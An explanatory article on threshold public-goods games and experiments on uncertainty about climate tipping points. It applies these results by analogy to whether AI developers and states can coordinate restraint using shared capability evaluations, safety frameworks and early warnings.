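# Shared capability evaluations and uncertainty about where AI becomes dangerous

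## Thresholds, capability tests and conditional promises

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers and government institutes run these tests mainly in dangerous domains, for instance to learn how much a system could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In a shared evaluation, more than one developer or state has access to the methods, the results or the model itself.

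Several companies and states are building increasingly capable AI systems. They may agree that systems beyond some level of capability would put everyone at risk, but nobody knows where that level is. If they knew, each might willingly stop short of it or slow down to prepare. A developer that stops too early gives up money and position to avoid a danger that may be years away, but one that stops too late may not get another chance. Sharing test results, forecasts and accident reports might show all of them roughly where the danger begins. Economists have studied a similar question in climate policy, using games in which a group must pay enough to avoid a shared loss.

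*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI hazards, notes that parties can all recognise that a safety measure would benefit them and still underinvest in it, because each would rather let the others pay. Competition makes this worse, because developers and states that value safety may still believe that going slower would put them at a strategic disadvantage (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). The same paper cautions that game models of such situations apply to real AI development only as far as their assumptions hold.

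### Games with and without a threshold

The standard model of this free-riding is the public goods game. Four players each have $10 and decide, without seeing what the others do, how much to put into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they gave. Each dollar given becomes two, but the giver gets only 50 cents back, so the giver loses 50 cents while the group gains a dollar. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, which also uses four players and doubling, gives the general condition that the multiplier must be greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players. Giving would shrink the total if the multiplier were below 1, and would return more to the giver than they put in if it were above the number of players.

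Now change the rules. The four players still have $10 each, but the organiser no longer doubles anything. The pot pays for protection. If it reaches $20, all players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, all of them lose 90 per cent of what they have left. The $20 is the threshold, the total contribution needed to prevent the loss. Here is what one player takes home in each game:

| | The other three give their share | The other three give nothing |
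|---|---|---|
| Public goods game: give $10 | $20 | $5 |
| Public goods game: give nothing | $25 | $10 |
| Threshold game: give $5 | $5 | $0.50 |
| Threshold game: give nothing | $1 | $1 |

In the public goods game, each player does better by giving nothing, whatever the others do. If everyone defects by giving nothing, they end up with $10 each when they could have had $20, which makes the game a prisoners' dilemma. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a prisoners' dilemma.

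The threshold game has two equilibria in which everyone does the same thing. When all four players give $5, the pot holds exactly $20. A player who then gives even one dollar less causes the loss for everyone and ends up with 60 cents instead of $5, while a player who gives more gains nothing. When nobody gives, a single player's $10 can't fill the pot, so any gift is wasted. This is a coordination game. The players all prefer the same equilibrium, but each player's best choice depends on what the others will do. The best-known two-player form is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the right choice only for a hunter who trusts the partner to stay.

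*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) combines a prisoners' dilemma and a coordination game. Each unit of emissions that a country cuts brings every country a small benefit by lessening "gradual" climate change. The cut costs that country more than it gets back, but less than all the countries gain together, so with gradual change alone they face a prisoners' dilemma. The game also includes "dangerous" change, a catastrophic loss that every country suffers if total cuts fall short of a threshold. When the loss is large enough and the countries know the threshold, the dilemma becomes a coordination game, but uncertainty about the threshold turns it back into a prisoners' dilemma.

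It isn't obvious which of these games AI developers are playing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers two parties who each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems. The model's only parameter is r, the size of the risk. If two such processes are twice as risky as one, then at r = 1/4 both parties gain by starting, so there is no problem to solve. At r = 3/4 they are in a prisoners' dilemma, and at r = 3/2 starting is a mistake even for a purely self-interested party. But if a second process adds no risk to the first, r = 3/2 gives a stag hunt, in which each party should hold back if the other does and go ahead if the other does. All four results follow if a party gains 1 by starting and both parties lose r for each process that adds risk. So two developers who don't know how large the risk is, or whether their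 risks add up, don't know whether they need an enforceable agreement, reassurance about each other, or neither.

### What the players know

Players can be uncertain about a threshold in more than one way. Suppose that in the four-player game a fair die sets the threshold after everyone has paid: $15 on a 1 or 2, $20 on a 3 or 4, and $25 on a 5 or 6. The players know the range of possible thresholds and the odds of each. This is threshold uncertainty, and economists call the general condition risk. Now suppose that someone has weighted the die and the players don't know how. They still know the range but no longer know the odds, which is threshold ambiguity. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) traces the distinction to the economist Frank Knight, writing in 1921, and to the paradox Daniel Ellsberg published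 in 1961. Research since Ellsberg has typically found that people dislike unknown odds.

Dangerous AI capability looks more like the weighted die. Nobody can count from past cases how often systems of a given ability caused a catastrophe, and experts who give probabilities are reporting judgements. Developers also have private information about their own models, from tests that rivals and governments have never seen. This imbalance itself matters because, as Dannenberg and colleagues note from earlier research, people are more averse to unknown odds when somebody else is better informed.

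Suppose three developers each run the same test in private, and each finds that its newest model can almost guide a novice through making a weapon. All three have learned the same thing, but none knows that the others have, so none can count on the others to slow down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls this mutual knowledge and illustrates it with a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may believe that she alone has heard. Once one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

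An announcement can change behaviour even when it tells people nothing new. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, diners cannot see their own faces, and two of them have sauce on theirs. Each of the two sees the other's messy face, so both already know that at least one diner is messy. The cook announces this fact and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if the other had seen only clean faces, she would have known at once that the cook meant her. The other didn't move, so she must have seen a messy face, which can only belong to the diner doing the reasoning. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring.

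In a coordination game, a player needs reason to expect that the others will cooperate, and common knowledge of the threshold helps provide it. In a prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others know or do, so announcing the facts publicly doesn't change the incentive.

### Tests, frameworks and promises

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, explains capability evaluations through the example of biological weapons. Ideally, a tester would recruit people without expertise, give some of them an AI model, ask all of them to produce a biological weapon, and compare the results. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, ranging from laboratory work with a harmless organism to questions about biology and chemistry, which were the most common kind when the primer appeared. A model that answers such questions badly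 would probably be little help to someone making a weapon. A good score is harder to interpret, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability levels to safeguards. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four levels, from "low" to "critical". If a model still rated "high" with its safeguards in place, OpenAI could keep developing it but not deploy it; a "critical" rating also ruled out further development. That year, sixteen companies announced that they would write similar frameworks. The text they endorsed called for thresholds of intolerable risk, set with input from trusted actors, including home governments where appropriate.

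An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event is observed. That observation is called the trigger. In an example from a Carnegie Endowment primer, if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. People who expect such a model next year can make the same promise as people who think it will never exist, which is a large part of its appeal where people disagree about how close the danger is. They still have to agree on which capability counts and how to test for it. According to the primer, such promises are also better suited to the risk of a few distinct catastrophes than to harms that build up over many smaller incidents.

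### From evidence to action

Shared evaluations can have the same effect on AI developers as a known threshold has on the players in the game only if four things happen in order.

1. **Evidence is shared.** Test results, forecasts and incident reports reach the rivals and governments whose choices matter.
2. **The range narrows.** From this evidence the parties can rule out some of the levels at which danger might begin.
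3. **Incentives change.** The range becomes so narrow that each party expects its own restraint to make the difference, and expects the others to see things the same way.
4. **Action comes in time.** The parties have safeguards in place before anyone crosses the threshold.

An early-warning signal is evidence that narrows or moves the range in which a threshold might lie before anyone crosses it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) discusses such signals for the climate, where statistical signs that a system is losing resilience could show that a tipping point is near.

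Any step between a shared test and a working safeguard can fail. Two governments may read the same test report and still disagree about how far the model is from being dangerous, so the report does not narrow their uncertainty. Even if the range of estimates shrinks, it may remain too wide to persuade anyone to act. A party with every reason to act may also need a long lead time, which is the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it in place. For example, it may need many months to protect its model weights, the files of numbers that anyone who stole them could use to run the model. More information may not always help the group, either. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which counts disruptive technologies such as AI among its examples, treats it as an open question whether paying to learn a threshold helps or harms the effort to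 avoid disaster.

Barrett and Dannenberg considered uncertainty about the climate threshold largely irreducible and advised negotiators to look for other strategies, such as trade restrictions against countries that stay outside a treaty. The hope is that testing will reduce more of the uncertainty about AI, because a developer can test a model many times before releasing it, which is impossible with the climate.

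| In the games | In AI |
|---|---|
| Contributions: money that players pay into the pot | Capability that a party forgoes or delays, and what it spends on safeguards |
| Threshold: the total contribution needed to prevent the loss | The level of capability beyond which a large shared loss occurs |
| Warning: news that narrows the range of possible thresholds | Shared test results, capability forecasts and incident reports |
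| Loss: most of every player's remaining money | Harm that reaches everyone, such as an attack with a biological weapon |

The two thresholds seem opposed, since players try to reach theirs and developers try to stay below theirs. Barrett and Dannenberg resolve the same problem by counting a country's contribution as the emissions it cuts from what it would otherwise have emitted, and an AI developer's restraint can be counted the same way. The mapping is an analogy, and AI danger may rise gradually. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models it that way, with two competing firms and a risk of disaster that depends on how far the leader has outrun progress in safety.

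The AI threshold can also move. For example, tighter control over DNA synthesis might make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with an expert adviser, and a model that was too dangerous before would then be less so. Developers' restraint also may not add up the way players' contributions to the pot do. Five dollars from one player can replace five from another, but if a single developer can cross the threshold alone, the restraint of all the others does not make up for it. That case resembles a stag hunt with many hunters, which fails if any one of them defects.

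## Why an unknown threshold weakens cooperation

In the four-player threshold game, everyone suffered the loss if the group's contributions fell even one dollar short. If players know only a range of possible thresholds, contributing a little less makes the loss slightly more likely, and a player may decide the money saved is worth the extra risk. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how wide the range can be before this happens and tested the answer on students.

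### The dividing line

Ten players each have ten cheap chips, which cost €0.10 each to contribute, and ten expensive chips, which cost €1 each. Every chip in the pot pays each player €0.05, whoever contributed it. If the pot holds fewer chips than the threshold, every player loses €15. The threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between a lowest value, Qmin, and a highest value, Qmax. The group can't get above Qmin with cheap chips alone.

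Suppose nine of the ten players contribute their full shares. If the tenth does the same, the pot will reach Qmax and be completely safe. The tenth player considers holding back one expensive chip.

1. The player saves the price of the chip, c_B = €1.
2. The player also gives up the €0.05 that the chip would have paid back, which is b. The net saving is c_B − b = €0.95.
3. The pot is now one chip short of Qmax, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to 1/(Qmax − Qmin).
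4. Disaster would cost the player X = €15, so the expected cost of holding back is X/(Qmax − Qmin).

Full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium only if this expected cost is at least as large as the €0.95 saved. Rearranging gives the condition on the range:

Qmax − Qmin ≤ X/(c_B − b) = 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8

The right-hand side is the dividing line, the widest range of possible thresholds at which full cooperation is still an equilibrium. Here is what a player gains or loses by holding back one expensive chip when everyone else contributes fully:

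| Possible thresholds | Added chance of disaster | Expected cost | Net saving | Result for the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 100% | €15.00 | €0.95 | loses €14.05 |
| 145 to 155 | 10% | €1.50 | €0.95 | loses €0.55 |
| 140 to 160 | 5% | €0.75 | €0.95 | gains €0.20 |
| 100 to 200 | 1% | €0.15 | €0.95 | gains €0.80 |

With a range of 10 chips, a player doesn't gain by holding back a chip. With a range of 20, the player gains 20 cents, but the group as a whole loses €7, because all ten players face the extra risk and lose the chip's small return.

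Cooperation then breaks down. With thresholds from 140 to 160, a full share is ten cheap chips and six expensive ones. A player gains 20 cents by holding back one expensive chip and another 20 cents for each one after that, so the player keeps all six. If everyone does this, the pot holds 100 chips, far below the lowest possible threshold, and disaster is certain. The cheap chips then no longer reduce the risk of disaster, and each returns only 5 of the 10 cents it cost its owner, so the players keep those too. In the only equilibrium, nobody contributes. Each player leaves with €16, compared with €32 if all had given their full share. Both figures include €20 that the experimenters provided to keep anyone from ending up in debt.

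Even inside the dividing line, players can fail, because giving nothing remains an equilibrium there, as it was in the four-player game.

### Uncertainty about the size of the loss

Players may also know where the threshold lies but not how much they would lose by missing it. In theory this hardly matters. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, showed that players who care only about their average payoff can treat an uncertain loss as a certain loss of the average size. If the loss were equally likely to be €10 or €20, a player who left the group one chip short of a known threshold would lose €15 on average to save 95 cents.

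Barrett and Dannenberg compared the two kinds of uncertainty in a 2012 experiment. Players cooperated just as well when they didn't know the size of the loss, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. When the threshold was known to be 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine groups had no chance of avoiding the loss and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance.

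Governments and developers disagree about how many people an AI catastrophe would harm and about which systems could cause one. These results suggest that they could disagree substantially about the number of people harmed and still cooperate, as long as each thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. Disagreement about which systems could cause one would weaken cooperation more.

### A small change in the range

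The 2012 experiment did not test any ranges between complete certainty and 100 chips. For the 2014 study, Barrett and Dannenberg added three ranges in between, one just inside the dividing line and two outside it. Including the two earlier conditions, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg took part in 50 groups of ten, and each student played under only one condition.

The students played five practice rounds, with new partners each time. In the real game, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. Everyone saw all the proposals and pledges before choosing how much to contribute, and a computerised spinning wheel then set the threshold.

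| Possible thresholds | Chips needed for complete safety | Average pot | Outcome for the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 150 | 150.9 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 153.5 | 4 were completely safe, 6 had a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117.4 | none had any chance | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 112.9 | none had any chance | 46% |
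| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77.2 | 1 had a 7% chance, 9 had none | 18% |

The drop comes where the theory predicts, between a threshold range 10 chips wide and one 20 chips wide. Complete safety takes only half a chip more per player at 160 than at 155, so the larger contribution can hardly explain the drop. The best group in the 140-to-160 condition collected 139 chips, one fewer than the lowest possible threshold. The groups in the 145-to-155 condition did well even though coordination was harder for them, because ten players can't divide 155 whole chips equally and some had to give 16 while others gave 15.

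Outside the dividing line, people still gave much more than the zero expected of self-interested players, but most of what they gave cost them little. In the widest range, 36 per cent gave exactly ten chips, the number they could contribute for €1 in total, and 30 per cent gave nothing. Only two of the hundred players contributed all twenty.

Uncertainty about the threshold lowered contributions but not pledges. The average player pledged 14.7 chips when the threshold was known and 15.8 when it could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, but average contributions fell from 15.1 to 7.7. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, asked players in both conditions what their pledges were for. When the threshold was known, 71 per cent wanted to signal what they would really do or to build trust, whereas 66 per cent of those facing an uncertain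 threshold wanted to get others to contribute more. Players seem to have recognised this, since nine in ten trusted the others' pledges at least somewhat when the threshold was known, but only a third did when it was uncertain.

That paper also compared the uncertain threshold with a game that had no threshold. In theory nobody should contribute in either game, yet the average pot held 77 chips with the uncertain threshold and 49 without one. The extra 28 chips would be worth having in the real climate, where every cut in emissions does a little good. In the game, they did almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe, because nearly every group still ended up below the lowest possible threshold.

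Earlier experiments had not found such a sharp break. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, moderate increases in uncertainty made no significant difference in those studies, and only very large ones reduced contributions. Those studies typically used groups of five players who couldn't communicate, and each player went through every range in turn. The 2014 game had larger groups, and its ranges fell on both sides of a line that the experimenters had calculated in advance. The game is good evidence that such a line can exist, but it used only ten groups per condition and one set of prices.

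### When nobody knows the odds

In the spinning-wheel experiment, players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg and colleagues did not tell some of their players how likely each threshold was. They gave 180 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account was below the threshold at the end, all players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

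Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another ten knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. The last ten faced threshold ambiguity, meaning that they didn't know the odds. The experimenters had sent one participant to another room to distribute 52 balls among the same thirteen values in any way, without saying why. A draw from these balls later set the threshold. The experimenters didn't know the odds either, so the players had no reason to suspect that anyone was better informed than they were.

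All ten groups with the known threshold reached it, contributing an average of €121. The average was €101 for groups with known odds and €83 for groups with unknown odds. If the threshold had turned out to be €120, two of the groups with known odds would have reached it, and none of those with unknown odds would have.

Part of that decline is sensible. With possible thresholds as high as €240, a group would have to give up everything it owned to be completely safe, and would then have nothing left to protect. A total contribution of €100 maximises the group's expected earnings and gives a 46 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Groups that knew the odds contributed close to this amount on average, far more than the €40 or less that purely self-interested players would have given. There is weaker evidence that ambiguity reduces cooperation further. Once Dannenberg and colleagues controlled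 for each group's initial proposals and first-round payments, the difference between groups with known and unknown odds was no longer statistically significant.

In both uncertain conditions, average payments declined over the ten rounds, but groups that paid more in the first round also tended to pay more in the rest. The correlation was 0.72 with known odds and 0.78 with unknown odds. The group with the lowest total in the experiment faced unknown odds and paid €6 in the first round and €26 overall. The group with the highest total in the same condition paid €14 in the first round and €118 overall. Players' proposals beforehand were a much poorer guide to what their group later paid, and with unknown odds the correlation was not significant.

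Dannenberg and colleagues think early payments worked as a credible commitment because they cost money and proposals didn't. Many people will contribute if they see others doing so and stop if they feel exploited. When asked afterwards, 40 per cent of the players with unknown odds said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 per cent of those who knew the threshold. But nobody assigned groups to start high or low, so the experiment can't fully separate the influence of early payments from differences between the players. A group that happened to contain generous people would have paid more in every round even if nobody had influenced anyone.

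If early payments do influence others, AI developers who are unsure where danger begins will probably respond more to what a rival has already given up, such as by delaying a release, than to what it says it will do.

### When the lowest contribution decides

All of these games add up everyone's contributions, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) compares this rule with a weakest-link rule, under which every player must reach the threshold. For example, an airport with lax security can let a hijacker through however careful the other airports are.

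They used a game very like Barrett and Dannenberg's, with 580 students in Vienna, also in groups of ten. Under the summation rule the threshold was 150 tokens, or lay between 140 and 160, or between 100 and 200. Under the weakest-link rule they divided these numbers by ten, so each player had to give 15 tokens, or an unknown number from 14 to 16, or one from 10 to 20. The players could again exchange proposals and pledges. These were the average chances of reaching the threshold:

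| | Known threshold | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 60% | 74% | 50% |
| Weakest link | 90% | 46% | 15% |

Under summation, uncertainty made no statistically significant difference. This contradicts Barrett and Dannenberg's results, in which a range of 100 to 200 left almost every group with no chance of reaching the threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, uncertainty was very harmful, which is the opposite of what theory suggests. A weakest-link player who gives one token less than everyone else lowers the whole group's level and loses far more than they save, even in the wide range. Matching the others is therefore an equilibrium at every level in the range.

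A few low contributors cause the problem. Average contributions under the weakest-link rule hardly changed with uncertainty, but the share of players who gave fewer than 15 tokens rose from 1 per cent to 17 per cent in the wide range. At that rate, a random group of ten has only about a 16 per cent chance of containing no such player. Under summation, the other players could have made up the shortfall.

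Carlsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why their summation groups did so much better than the earlier ones. First, their players mostly kept their pledges, perhaps because they had played no practice rounds in which they could watch others break theirs. Carlsson and colleagues doubt that such a small procedural change would matter so much. Second, an expensive token cost €0.50 in Vienna, while an expensive chip cost €1 in Magdeburg, with the same loss and return per token. This difference moves the dividing line from 15.8 to 15/0.45, or about 33. The range from 140 to 160 has a width of 20, which is below the new line, so in theory the groups can succeed there.

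The result for the range from 100 to 200 is harder to reconcile with the theory, because that range lies outside both lines. A player in Vienna still gained by holding back, but only about 30 cents per token, compared with 80 in Magdeburg. A weaker temptation may be easier to resist, especially for people who have just made a promise. In both studies, a player outside the line has a reason to hold back, but the results differ on how many people will act on it, so it remains uncertain how badly a wide range damages cooperation when contributions add up.

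Communication helped under both rules. Carlsson and colleagues had their students play one round without communication before the round with pledges. When the threshold was known, only 30 per cent of groups succeeded without communication under each rule. Under the weakest-link rule with a wide threshold range, communication raised the chance of success from 2 per cent to only 15 per cent.

### What moves the line

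The price change in Vienna shows how easily cooperation's tolerance for uncertainty can change. Doubling the loss from €15 to €30 would double the range of uncertainty that cooperation can withstand, to about 32 chips. Halving the price of protection has a slightly larger effect. A group that can't learn more about the threshold could therefore still restore cooperation by making protection cheaper.

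The formula also assumes that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range. In Barrett's more general version, a player compares the cost of one more unit of protection with the loss multiplied by the chance that the threshold lies exactly at that level. If all values are equally likely, that chance stays the same up to Qmax and then drops to zero, so players have a clear place to stop. With a bell-shaped distribution, the chance shrinks towards the upper end, so the last units of protection are worth very little to the player who pays for them, and players can't coordinate on removing all the risk. They may still coordinate on reducing it if the bell is narrow and the loss is large. Barrett considers equal odds unusually favourable to cooperation.

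The formula for the chip game doesn't include the number of players, but that number affects how much is at stake. Each player weighs only their own €15, while ten players together stand to lose €150. Adding players widens the gap between what is best for the group and what is best for each member, so uncertainty can make a group want more protection while its members provide less. Complete safety required 150 chips when the threshold was certain and 200 when its range was widest, yet players contributed only half as much in the widest range as they did under certainty.

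### From chips to AI

The figure of 15.8 is a number of chips, and AI capability has no comparable unit. Nobody can say whether the gap between two models on a biology test is larger or smaller than 15.8 chips. To calculate a dividing line for AI, one would need to know how much each step in capability is worth to the developer that takes it, how much that developer would lose in a catastrophe, and how likely each step is to cause one.

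These quantities also differ from party to party. A company can lose at most everything it has, while a government may count the harm to its whole population, so X could be far larger for the government. The two could then read the same evidence about where danger begins and reach opposite decisions about whether to hold back. A party that expects human extinction might hold back even if the range were enormous, while one that expects a damaging but limited accident might go ahead even if the range were narrow.

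Competition also changes how much a developer gives up by showing restraint. In the game, a player who keeps an expensive chip saves €1 whatever the others do. An AI developer that continues may gain more if its rivals have stopped, because it then has the market or the military advantage to itself. In the formula, the others' restraint raises c_B, which narrows the range that cooperation can survive.

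The chip players also knew the range before they made their only choice. AI developers choose repeatedly as new evidence comes in, so their situation is closer to the experiments Hurlstone and colleagues discuss, in which players receive warnings during the game.

The Vienna results may matter most here, because the weakest-link rule describes AI better than a common pot does if one developer can cross the threshold alone. Under that rule, even a narrow threshold range of 14 to 16 tokens cut the chance of success from 90 per cent to 46 per cent. There are fewer leading AI developers than the ten players in those groups, which should make it easier for all of them to hold back. But if their estimates of the threshold differ, the danger comes from whichever developer thinks it is furthest away.

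## What an early warning does in the experiments

By the time AI developers learn more about where danger begins, they may no longer trust each other enough to act on what they learn. Hurlstone and colleagues first gave groups a very wide range for where danger began, then narrowed it without notice halfway through the game to see whether people would change their behavior.

### A surprise halfway through

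The 240 participants, all from the University of Western Australia campus, played in 40 groups of six. They played by the rules of Dannenberg and colleagues' ten-round game. Each player had $40 and could pay up to $4 a round, and groups that missed the threshold faced the same 90 per cent loss. Before rounds 1 and 6, each player made a non-binding proposal for the group's total and a non-binding pledge of their own contribution.

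Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it was equally likely to be any whole dollar amount from $0 to $240. At the start of round 6, ten of these groups read on their screens that the threshold now lay between $84 and $156. Another ten read that it lay between $108 and $132, and the last ten received no news. Nobody had told the players that a warning might come.

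| | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss | Groups that were completely safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold ($120) | $119.00 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 9 of 10 |
| No warning ($0–240) | $101.40 | 3 of 10 | 42% | none |
| Wide warning ($84–156) | $109.40 | 4 of 10 | 38% | none |
| Narrow warning ($108–132) | $124.20 | 7 of 10 | 61% | 2 of 10 |

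A group's chance of avoiding the loss depends on where its total payments fall in the range. After the narrow warning, for example, a total of $120 is the midpoint of the range and gives a 50 per cent chance.

The average chance of being safe was 38 per cent with the wide warning and 42 per cent without it. This doesn't necessarily mean that the warning did harm, because it also ruled out every threshold below $84, at which most groups would have been safe anyway. A group that paid $101 had a 42 per cent chance with no warning, a 24 per cent chance under the wide warning and no chance under the narrow one. Groups that received the narrow warning therefore had to pay more than $101 to have any chance, and most of them did.

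With only ten groups per condition, some of these differences could easily be due to luck. The next table compares each condition with the groups that received no warning. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| | Payments in rounds 6–10 | Groups that paid at least $120 | Chance of avoiding the loss |
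|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | p = 0.025 | p = 0.020 | p = 0.002 |
| Wide warning | p = 0.224 | p = 1.000 | p = 0.677 |
| Narrow warning | p = 0.002 | p = 0.179 | p = 0.162 |

The narrow warning reliably made people pay more. Payments jumped in round 6 and then gradually declined. The warning may also have made groups more likely to succeed, but the experiment had too few groups to establish that. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that ten groups per condition were not enough to dependably detect an effect of this size, and they think more groups would probably have produced a significant result. The wide warning had no reliable effect on anything, although payments in those groups stayed roughly level while payments in the unwarned groups fell from round to round.

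An earlier experiment gave reason to doubt that any warning would work this late. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made the first three rounds of decisions, forcing three players in each group to pay the maximum and the other three to pay nothing. When the players took over, those who had paid nothing still paid much less than the others. Groups largely escaped this pattern if they could exchange pledges. In the 2025 experiment, players could exchange new pledges immediately after the warning, so part of the warning's effect may have come from the chance to make a new agreement in response to it.

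The warned groups were also still cooperating when the warning came. Payments in the first five rounds did not differ significantly among the four conditions, so players in these groups had seen each other contribute about as much as players who knew the threshold did. The experiment therefore shows that a precise warning can raise contributions in a group that is still cooperating, but not that it can revive cooperation after it has collapsed, as it did in most of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups.

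### When the threshold turns out to be closer

The midpoint of the range stayed at $120 throughout the 2025 experiment, so the warnings made players more certain about where the danger was but did not indicate that it was nearer than they had thought. A dangerous result in an AI test could do both. Hurlstone, White and Newell examined this case in a 2026 manuscript, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. They recruited 750 people in the United Kingdom online and put them in 150 groups of five.

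Each player had 40 tokens worth 50 pence each, and the other rules were the same. In the two warned conditions, the threshold was at first between 50 and 150 tokens. Before round 6, a warning changed the range to 135 to 165 tokens in one condition and 145 to 155 in the other. This raised the expected threshold from 100 tokens to 150, which in the game means that disaster is closer and takes more to prevent. In four further conditions, also with 25 groups each, players had the same information throughout. The medians below come from Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Supplementary Materials*.

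| Possible thresholds | Median total paid | Groups that paid at least 100 | Groups that paid at least 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, known | 108 | 100% | not reported |
| 50–150 | 114 | 80% | not reported |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 140 | probably 96% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 148 | 100% | 36% |
| 100–200 | 142 | nearly all | 28% |
| 150, known | 152 | nearly all | 64% |

The manuscript gives 90 per cent where the table has "probably 96%". The 90 per cent figure can't be right, because 90 per cent of 25 groups is 22.5. The p-value reported for the same comparison is 0.190, which fits 24 groups out of 25, or 96 per cent. The supplement doesn't settle the matter, because it reports median payments but no success rates. The error doesn't affect the figures for 150 tokens.

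Both warnings raised total contributions significantly above those of groups that kept the original range of 50 to 150. The warned groups also contributed more in the second half than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the beginning. But they had spent the first half contributing towards a lower threshold, and they could add at most 100 tokens in the remaining five rounds. By the end, they had roughly caught up with the groups that started with the higher range. They were not significantly more likely to reach 150 tokens, even after the more precise warning.

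That warning may have helped groups reach the threshold they had originally expected. All 25 groups that received it contributed at least 100 tokens, compared with 20 of the 25 that received no warning, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The warning looks successful when judged by the old target, but nearly two-thirds of the groups that received it fell short of the new midpoint.

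One problem is that a higher threshold leaves less to protect. When the threshold is 100 tokens, five players who pay equal shares keep 20 tokens each. When it is 150, they keep 10. If nobody pays anything, disaster takes 90 per cent of each player's 40 tokens and leaves them with 4. Successful cooperation is therefore worth 16 tokens per player at the lower threshold and only 6 at the higher one. This may be why just 64 per cent of groups reached a threshold of 150 even when they knew exactly where it was. If a test showed that AI systems become dangerous much sooner than expected, developers would likewise have to give up more, and some might decide that restraint was no longer worthwhile.

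Hurlstone and colleagues published the first of the two experiments in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2025. Hurlstone's list, *Publications*, still showed the second as a submitted manuscript in June 2026, so its results should count as provisional. However, the second has the larger sample, with 25 groups per condition, and its players varied more in age than the students usually recruited.

### Aiming for the middle

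After the narrow warning in 2025, each group of six players could have made itself completely safe by paying $22 per player, or $132 in total. Only two groups in ten paid that much. The groups proposed paying about $120, which would have left them with an even chance of disaster.

This was a poor bargain for the group. If every player pays $20, each has $20 left but faces a 50 per cent chance of losing all but $2 of it, for an average of $11. If every player pays $22, each keeps $18 for certain. Paying the extra $2 therefore leaves a player $7 better off on average, provided that the other five pay it too.

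Once the others have agreed to do so, though, a selfish player can gain by going back to $20:

1. The group's total falls from $132 to $130, so there is a 2 in 24 chance, about 8 per cent, that it misses the threshold.
2. The player keeps $20 if the group succeeds and $2 if it fails, which averages $18.50.
3. Paying the full $22 would have left the player with $18, so holding back gains 50 cents.
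4. Each of the other five players loses $1.35 on average.

After the wide warning, complete safety costs each player $26, and a player who holds back $2 gains $1.60. The narrow warning greatly reduced the temptation to hold back but did not remove it. By this calculation, holding back in the 2025 game stops being profitable only when the range falls to about $18, and the narrow warning's range was $24.

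Hurlstone and colleagues built a simplified model that treats the ten rounds as a single decision. In the model, self-interested players pay a total of about $125 after the narrow warning, close to the real groups' average of $124.20. They conclude that the warning moved groups from one equilibrium to another. But the model also predicts that self-interested players with no warning would pay only about $11, while the real groups paid $101. It would be odd for people to ignore self-interest for five rounds and then follow it almost exactly. The groups may instead have aimed for the middle of whatever range they were given, which happens to be close to the model's prediction.

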